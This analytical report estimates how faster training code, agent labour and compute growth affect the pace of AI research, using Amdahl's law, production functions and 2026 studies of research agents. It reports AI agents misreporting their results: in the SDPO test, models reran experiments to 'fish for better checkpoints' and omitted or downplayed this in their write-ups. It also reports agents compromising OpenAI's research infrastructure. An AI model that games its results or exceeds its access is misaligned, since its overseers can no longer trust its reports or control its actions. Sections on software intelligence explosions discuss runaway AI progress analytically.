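The last column below assumes that a company's spending stays flat and that it gains only from better chips, which Epoch AI says have become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

| Speedup across all jobs | At 4× a year (OpenAI) | At 2.6× a year (world) | At 1.3× a year (flat spending) |
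|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (AlphaEvolve's gain for Gemini) | 3 days | 4 days | 14 days |
| 1.05 (average gain from Google's autotuner) | 13 days | 19 days | 68 days |
| 1.11 (estimated gain from faster calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 27 days | 40 days | 145 days |
| 2.50 (the limit at an MFU of 40%) | 8 months | 11.5 months | 3.5 years |

At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, a speedup as large as Gemini's adds as much compute as the company gets from three days of new chips. Perfect code, which no company will reach, would add only as much as eight months of growth, and only once. To match that growth, kernel tuning would have to make every job four times as fast each year.

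This comparison applies to code that does the same arithmetic faster. Better training methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 a year, depending on the estimate. That rate is much closer to the growth in chips.

The growth figures also understate how much chips depend on kernels. H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical peak performance, but a chip running at 20% MFU does half as much useful work as the same chip at 40%. Each new generation of chips needs new kernels to reach a good MFU, such as FlashAttention-4 for Blackwell. Some kernel work therefore goes into getting the expected performance from new chips, and a company that stopped doing it would get less from each chip it bought.

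Tuning code is better value than buying more chips. Google's autotuning saves 8 to 30 times what it costs to run, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. Companies can do both, and the gains multiply. A company with four times as many chips and code that runs 1.05 times as fast can do 4.2 times as much work, with nearly all of the growth coming from the chips.

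Chip growth may already explain some of the progress that people credit to AI agents. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the research compute that Anthropic would have added to supply its more productive researchers.

Tuning will matter more if chip growth slows. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of compute, partly by taking a larger share of it. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year. Within five years they would have about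 80%, and after that they could grow little faster than chip production.

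## Data, evaluation and human judgement in the research cycle

Faster training code shortens the runs in a research project, but someone still has to prepare the data, check whether a result is real and decide what to try next. The more time these steps take, the less a faster run speeds up the project. AI agents have begun to do some of this work too, so the limit it places on the overall speedup is changing.

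### Where researchers' time goes

Anyone with a record of how researchers spend their hours could use Amdahl's law to calculate the maximum speedup of a whole project, but no company or research group seems to have published such a record. The best available evidence comes from interviews and lists of tasks.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. Writing code, debugging and monitoring training runs often took a lot of their time. High-level planning took relatively little, but a project's productivity depended on it. Some participants' descriptions suggested that agents able to pass certain engineering tests might automate work that fills half of researchers' hours. If the remaining work still took as long, each researcher could do at most twice as much. One participant warned that automating a task could affect a project much more or much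 less than the hours spent on that task would suggest.

These descriptions are probably out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff say coding agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. As agents take over such work, the tasks they can't do make up a larger share of researchers' time.

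Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a newer and more detailed list, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (little or no human involvement), and calls the ratings quite subjective. They can't be converted into time saved because the list doesn't give the hours spent on each task. If agents automated half the tasks, those tasks might have taken a tenth of researchers' hours or nine-tenths.

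OpenAI has since used the same list to classify the text that its researchers' coding agents produce. In January 2026, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. These figures measure what researchers delegate, not how they spend their own time.

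METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring hours. For seven METR staff in January 2026, it estimates that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The author believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower.

One reason for the difference is that people take on different tasks when they have an agent. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much time they saved. An agent that helps a researcher build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten speeds up that task tenfold. But if the researcher would never have built the dashboard by hand, building it took an hour from the rest of the project.

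### Data and training environments

Before training starts, a team has to collect data, remove duplicates and poor material, and often generate more data with another model. Faster code prevents stalls while data loads, and it also speeds up parts of this earlier work. To test a filter, for example, researchers can train one small model on the filtered text and another on the original, and faster training gives them the result sooner. Faster inference makes synthetic data cheaper. But neither helps a specialist write examples more quickly, and real-world experiments take as long as before.

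*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about a recent test of research agents, lists the need for such real-world data among the possible bottlenecks. It adds that some bottlenecks go unnoticed until progress reaches them. For example, developers did not realize how much high-quality reinforcement learning environments would matter until the environments proved useful.

An environment gives a model a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. The scoring is hard to get right because a model in training can learn to exploit any flaw in it. Kernels are much easier to score automatically than research ideas, since their speed and correctness are fairly easy to define, but NVIDIA still had to build defences against many kinds of false speedup.

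Environments also have to be secure. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The computing power going into reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks, a delay that faster kernels would not have shortened.

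Some of the GPUs stayed in use when such restrictions applied. In August, new security rules limited where researchers could run OpenAI's Astra model. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but the number allocated to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop.

Data may also account for much of what researchers call software progress. If a newer model matches an older one's score with less compute partly because it was trained on better text, the whole reduction in compute still counts as algorithmic progress under the usual measure.

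Gundlach's yearly gains for the NanoGPT speedrun, 1.61 with the data held fixed and about 2.2 with gains from data, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 40% of the total:

ln(2.2 / 1.61) / ln(2.2) = 0.40

If agents doubled the pace of all the other improvements while data kept improving at its current pace, the yearly gain would rise from 2.2 to 1.61² × (2.2 / 1.61) = 3.5, making overall progress 1.6 times as fast. Data's 40% share is only as reliable as Gundlach's rough estimate of the gain from data. It also comes from a small model trained on web text, and the share could be quite different in reinforcement learning.

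### How many runs a small improvement needs

Two runs of the same training code usually end with slightly different losses. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines its random choices, such as the starting weights. If researchers run each version of the code only once, they can mistake a useless change for a helpful one, or the reverse.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* provides figures for a worked example. To claim a record in its version of the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent must run its code on eight fixed seeds, and the average loss must be below 3.27859, slightly under the usual target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose that extra margin of 0.00141 so that luck alone would pass only about one time in a thousand. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-thousand result lies 3.09 standard errors from the mean, so the margin implies this standard deviation for single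 runs:

standard deviation = 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 = 0.0013

Now suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new version of the code is better than the old one. A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

runs per version = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

| True difference in loss | Runs per version | Total runs |
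|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.002 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 27 | 54 |
| 0.0005 | 108 | 216 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Faster training code shortens each run but doesn't reduce the number needed to detect a given difference. If the code becomes 10 times faster, a team can do 10 times as many runs in the same time and detect differences about 3.2 times smaller (the square root of 10). A 52-fold speedup would let it detect differences about 7 times smaller.

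Good experimental design can save runs as well. GPUs are not perfectly deterministic, so the same code gives slightly different results even on the same seed. Prime Intellect deliberately did not mention this to the agents, but they discovered it in 42 of about 100 attempts at the speedrun. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent could compare two versions on one seed and detect a smaller difference with the same number of runs. The stronger models also tested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when that seemed worthwhile.

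Extra runs are misleading when researchers keep only the best one. Among 20 runs of identical code, the lowest loss will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, a false improvement of 0.0024. This is well over Prime Intellect's margin for a record.

At two seconds per run, repeating a CIFAR-10 solution 200 times, as in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, would take less than seven minutes of training, but a company can't repeat a three-month final training run 200 times.

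### Confirming a result at larger scale

Because some methods help only small models, a team also has to test a promising change on larger ones. Suppose it uses four model sizes, each needing 10 times as much compute as the one before. At the smallest size it runs the old and new versions seven times each, and at the other sizes it can afford only one run of each:

| Model size | Runs | Compute per run | Total compute |
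|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Second | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Third | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Largest | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The whole test takes 2,234 units. If an agent made the smallest model's training code 52 times as fast, but the new code didn't work for larger models, the team would save 0.6% of that total. Shared code that made every run 1.1 times as fast would save 9%.

The small model's speedup matters more earlier, when the team is choosing which ideas to test. Suppose it first tries 1,000 ideas at the smallest size, with one run each, and takes only the best one further. This takes 3,234 units in total, and the 52-fold speedup cuts that to about 2,240, so the same budget covers 1.44 times as much research. But with one run per idea, many apparent winners will just be lucky, and testing several of them at full scale would soon use up the saving.

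### Testing finished models

A lower training loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model, so researchers also test what a model can do. These tests are noisy too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Most papers report a score from one attempt per task. That score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt was counted, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points.

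By the same rule of thumb, confirming a 2-point improvement would take at least 16 × (1.5 / 2)² = 9 full passes through the benchmark for each model. With 500 tasks, that is 9,000 attempts across the two models. Faster training code doesn't speed up these attempts. Faster serving code speeds up the model's writing, but not the software tests that the agent has to wait for.

Hu and colleagues (2024) traced jobs in a data centre used to develop language models. They found that evaluation jobs were numerous and left their GPUs idle for much of the time. A GPU may wait while the job loads the model, for example, and again while CPUs check the answers. Small jobs on the newer SAKURAONE cluster also used their GPUs poorly, but that finding covers small jobs of every kind, not just evaluation.

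Suppose an evaluation takes 10 minutes, with 3 spent loading the model, 5 generating answers and 2 checking them. If the model answers 10 times faster, the whole evaluation takes 5.5 minutes, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Loading the next model while checking the previous model's answers could save time without a faster kernel.

### Reviewing and supervising agents

Agents can write code faster than people can check it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company thinks this figure overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity and not quality. Human code review then became "a new bottleneck", which Anthropic describes as an example of Amdahl's law. If engineers had spent no more time on review than before, each line would have received an eighth of the attention. Employees also produced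 far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

These figures don't mean that OpenAI's research moves three times as fast. An hour of an agent's running time may produce much less than an hour of a researcher's work, or go into something nobody would otherwise have done. Agents also need supervision. When they successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of them.

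OpenAI warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so the overall pace "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". It reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But its computing capacity had also grown significantly since 2025, and more compute would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

### Tests of inventing a method

Most tests of research agents give them a number to improve, such as the running time of a kernel. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that was closer to a real project. Two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

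GPT-5.6 Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved only 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods that were already known. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than their work justified. When they struggled, they repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Someone would have to check every claim before building on it, which adds to the review work that already slows companies down.

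Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seemed to have learned about SDPO from their training data, but neither matched the original paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. The test covers only one method, but the result suggests that agents had trouble both finding a research idea and carrying it out.

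### Agents with time and money left over

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, a method they call shadow evaluation. One question was how to control a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and separate credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

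The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired failing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

More computing speed would not have fixed the main problems. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with reasonable ideas, much like the original authors', then dropped the most ambitious ones after tests on small or artificial datasets. A test with too little data can hide a real effect, which is the opposite error from mistaking luck for progress. One agent tried six signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when all six failed, concluded that no such signal would work.

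The agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. Each agent also had a reviewer, another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and never accepted a draft. Its criticisms largely matched those the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a different approach.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software and found nearly all the same failures.

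In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested newer models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a later round, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research tasks, which gave agents 12 hours and required them to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

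### Evidence that agents are taking over these steps

Agents are nevertheless doing more of the work that used to need a person. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. This should ease the review bottleneck, though people still have to catch the other bugs.

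The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a case of AI carrying out post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Sol did this from a fairly vague prompt. Kirgis and colleagues write that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, and point out that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention it.

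Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly, by asking Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better answer 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, released about five months later, did so 64% of the time.

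These were moments when the human choice was known to be poor. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held in general, a model would beat the researcher more often than not only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor ones:

0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.68

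Here p is the share of poor decisions. A model well below that level could still be useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell which of its suggestions to accept.

Prime Intellect's latest speedrun test suggests that judgement is improving along with speed. Prime Intellect gave 18 models the same code, which took 3,290 steps; the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 cut the number to 2,726 over almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8% in about a day. The best models also led over equal numbers of experiments, so their advantage did not come only from running more. They returned to ideas that had failed under earlier versions of the code and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models often abandoned a family of ideas after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced.

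None of the 18 models produced a fundamentally new method, but Anthropic argues that AI research rarely needs one. It says ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that kind of work, and faster training code lets them do more of it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development consists of improving well-defined measures and how much depends on the kind of open-ended research their agents failed at.

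## Estimating the effect on the overall pace of AI research

A production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs, can estimate the effect of faster code on the overall pace of research. For AI research, the two main inputs are experiment compute and labour. The estimates are fairly stable for small speedups, but for large ones they depend on a number that nobody has measured well.

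### Research as output from two inputs

A common choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the amount of research done per month, K is experiment compute, and L is the combined labour of people and AI agents. All three start at 1, so a Y of 2 means research is going at twice its original pace. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much research depends on compute. r sets how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r).

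If r is positive, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1−a), in which more of either input always raises output, but with diminishing returns. If r is negative, the inputs are complements, and the amount of one limits output no matter how much of the other is available.

A code speedup acts like extra K. If every experiment runs 1.25 times as fast, 1,000 GPUs do the work of 1,250, so K rises to 1.25 and L stays at 1. If the speedup applies to only part of experiment compute, Amdahl's law gives the new K.

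In the Cobb-Douglas case with an exponent of 2/3 on compute, a 1.25-fold speedup of all experiments gives 1.25^(2/3) = 1.16 times as much research. With a = 0.5 and r = −0.4, it gives:

Y = [0.5 × 1.25^(−0.4) + 0.5]^(−2.5) = 1.12

The gap between 1.16 and 1.12 comes almost entirely from the difference in a. Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5 also gives 1.12, and r = −0.4 with a = 2/3 also gives 1.16. For a speedup this small, how well labour can replace compute hardly affects the estimate.

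For large speedups it matters a great deal:

| Speedup of all experiments | Cobb-Douglas, exponent 2/3 | a = 0.5, r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.007 | 1.005 |
| 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 2.5 (perfect code at 40% MFU) | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| 52 | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.7 |

Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup of small-model training code applies only to runs that use that code. If such runs took 1% of experiment compute, K would rise to 1.01 and research output would rise by 0.7% in the Cobb-Douglas case. If they took 10%, K would rise to 1.11 and output by 7%. Treating the 52-fold speedup as a speedup of all experiments would wrongly imply that AI research now runs 3.5 to 14 times as fast.

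These figures assume that researchers keep the same mix of experiments. In practice they would probably run more of the kind that had become faster to run, and the gain would be larger. How much larger depends on how often a small model's results hold for a big one.

### What the companies' own choices reveal

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure r. It uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. Otherwise, compute per employee should have changed little.

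With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee.

But the compute needed for a realistic experiment grew as models got larger. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. The price of one experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

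In the first version, faster code always adds to K. In the second, a speedup that applies equally to experiments and final runs adds nothing to K if the company uses it to train a bigger final model, because each near-frontier experiment then grows too. The company can run more experiments only if it keeps its final model the same size.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. This assumption would distort the elasticity only if the true fraction changed over the decade. It matters most for the second estimate, because a fixed fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job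 advertisements and salary websites.

The disagreement matters less for modest speedups than for large ones. With a = 0.5, a 1.25-fold speedup would give 1.12 times as much research whether the elasticity is 2.58 or r is −0.4. A 52-fold speedup would give 19 times as much research with an elasticity of 2.58, but only 3.5 times as much with r = −0.4.

### Would compute hold back millions of AI researchers?

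Most of the debate about r concerns the reverse case, in which AI supplies huge amounts of labour and compute stays fixed. The question is whether AI could then speed up AI research more and more without new chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion.

Epoch AI has argued that limited compute would probably stop it early, because researchers need experiments to find out what works, and experiments need compute. No good estimate of r for AI research existed, so Epoch AI looked at the rest of the economy, where labour and capital are often complements. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.7, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. With that r and a = 0.5, even an infinite number of perfect AI researchers would make research only 5.7 times as fast, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

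Some of Tom Davidson's replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concern the use of economists' estimates of r. Economists estimate r from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that making every researcher at a company as good as its best one would speed up progress sixfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put r closer to 0, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize in days.

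Another of Davidson's replies applies directly to faster code. He argues that research depends on experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is good evidence against the most extreme form of the bottleneck, in which labour can't make up for missing experiments at all. It is weaker evidence against a milder form, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have compensated for the missing experiments.

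Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. He finds a maximum speed below 10 times today's pace implausible, given how much unlimited talent could do to design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the software. This argument relies on intuition about the point in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His best guess is that r is between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

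The same formula shows what this dispute means for code speedups. The table takes a = 0.5. Its second column holds compute fixed and lets labour grow without limit, and the last two columns give the rise in research output from making all experiments 1.25 times as fast:

| r | Ceiling on research speed | Gain with today's labour | Gain with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
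| −0.5 | 4 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 0 | None | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Once labour is plentiful, faster code is worth more the tighter the compute bottleneck, because it eases the shortage that limits research. If Epoch AI's argument is right, kernel work should therefore become more valuable as agents improve, but if r is close to 0, its value should stay about the same.

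Agents also run on chips, so faster serving code can add labour as well as experiments. If AI supplied all the labour and a 1.25-fold speedup applied to both inputs, research output would rise 1.25-fold whatever the values of a and r. Today people still supply part of L, and faster code doesn't increase their number.

### Estimates from 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, puts numbers on the Cobb-Douglas case:

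pace of software research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Greenblatt calls this formula a simplified version of the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with somewhat different constants. Labour in the formula means how much faster every employee works, in every activity from coding to meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help much less than having the same people work four times as fast. He treats the formula as usable for changes of less than about 30-fold, and considers exponents on compute from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With exponents in that range, making all experiments 1.25 times as fast would speed up software research by a factor of 1.07 to 1.17.

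Software is only part of AI progress, since companies also train on more chips each year. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to growth in training compute:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × pace of software research + 1/3

With a compute exponent of 0.45, the 1.25-fold speedup makes software research 1.11 times as fast and AI progress 1.07 times as fast. Doubling the pace of AI progress through code speedups alone would require experiments to run 7.7 times as fast. At an MFU of 40%, perfect code would make AI progress only 1.34 times as fast. Doubling the pace would therefore require better training methods, lower precision, more chips or more labour.

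Labour has risen most, though estimates differ widely. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer the rise from the eightfold increase in code merged per person at Anthropic. He applied the production function to labour itself, with coding and researchers' other work as the two inputs. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and got no help with the rest, eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times as productive.

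That figure barely changes with the elasticity. If other work could hardly replace code, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, and they would have needed a much larger speedup to produce eight times as much code. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, they would have to write code 23 times as fast while spending 17% of their time on it instead of 50%, and their productivity would rise 2.75-fold. Code quality affects the estimate more. If AI takes 1.83 lines to do what a person did in one, and speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

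METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, approached the question by measuring how fast the company's models were improving. Its central estimate is that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

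In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used the production function in reverse to estimate how much labour it takes to double overall progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, 4 to 9 times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, holding the new pace now takes something like 10 times the labour, and Anthropic's staff informally report 12 times.

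The table converts each estimate into a pace of progress with the Redwood Research formula, holding compute fixed:

| Estimate | Rise in labour | Software research | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Anthropic staff, March | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Redwood Research, April | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa, July | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Cotra, November | 10 | 3.55 | 2.70 |
| All experiments 1.25 times as fast | 1 | 1.11 | 1.07 |

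Cotra's figure gives more than a doubling because the formula leaves out the part of the tenfold rise that goes into finding harder ideas. The estimates also differ because better models arrived during the year. Still, the four estimates range from 1.55 to 10 for roughly the same company in the same year, which shows how little anyone outside the company can measure.

If experiment compute and labour both rise fourfold, research speeds up fourfold, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli uses this formula to lower METR's estimate of AI's share in Anthropic's acceleration. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by itself raises research output about 1.6-fold. A general 1.25-fold code speedup equals about two and a half months of that growth.

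### One-off gains

A speedup raises the pace of research once. Whether it changes the pace permanently depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard growth equation:

improvement per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output (Y in the production function), and δ is a constant. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. When β is above 0, each 1% improvement in A takes more research than the last.

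If λ equals β, and steadily growing research output jumps by a factor of 1.16 and then continues growing at its old rate, algorithms improve faster at first. But the company also reaches the harder ideas sooner, so the growth rate of efficiency gradually returns to its old value, and the algorithms end up 1.16 times as efficient as they would have been. If efficiency normally improves 2.8-fold a year, this puts the company permanently about 53 days ahead.

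If ideas never got harder to find, the lead would keep growing. Progress 1.16 times as fast would put the company 58 days ahead after one year and nearly 10 months ahead after five.

### When gains feed on themselves

A lasting rise in the growth rate needs a stream of new speedups, and for progress to keep accelerating, each must arrive sooner than the one before. A simple calculation gives the condition. Each general 1.25-fold speedup makes research 1.16 times as fast. If the next one takes h times as much work to find, the wait for it changes by a factor of h/1.16. With 12 months for the first speedup, the waits are:

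| Growth in work per speedup (h) | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10.9 months | 9.8 months | 8.1 months |
| 1.16 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.30 | 13.4 months | 15.1 months | 18.9 months |

Each speedup makes the next one arrive sooner only if the work needed grows by less than 16% each time. With a compute exponent of 0.45, the limit is about 11%. If compute and labour are complements, the limit falls with each speedup. With a = 0.5 and r = −0.4, the first speedup raises research output by 12%, but the tenth raises it by only 7%, because compute has grown faster than the labour of the people and agents who use it.

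Code speedups would reach their limit before then. At an MFU of 40%, code can become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips, with the same model and precision, and four speedups of 1.25 multiply to 2.44. The feedback loop therefore ends after four rounds, with research about 1.8 times as fast. Better training methods have no such obvious limit, so any longer loop has to depend on them or on more capable AI researchers.

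Tadepalli's model covers that longer loop. It drops the assumption that labour is a single quantity, under which enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. AI improves along two lines instead: capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. With chips and human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these exceed 1:

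efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η is how strongly better technology raises efficiency, μ is how fast it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A return of 1 means doubling the total research done so far doubles the quantity in question. If the return is below 1, each round of progress yields less research than the next round requires.

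Tadepalli uses data on recent progress to estimate capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Even when they hold, the acceleration may be gradual. If efficiency returns were exactly 1.07, total research would have to grow 1,000-fold to raise the growth rate by a factor of 1.6.

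Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations, and knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Faster serving code would count as efficiency progress. But the model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu do include experiment compute, and find that whether progress can explode depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If labour can easily replace compute, the returns to research may be high enough for an explosion, though they describe the evidence as mixed. If the two are complements and the number of chips is fixed, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion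 without AI.

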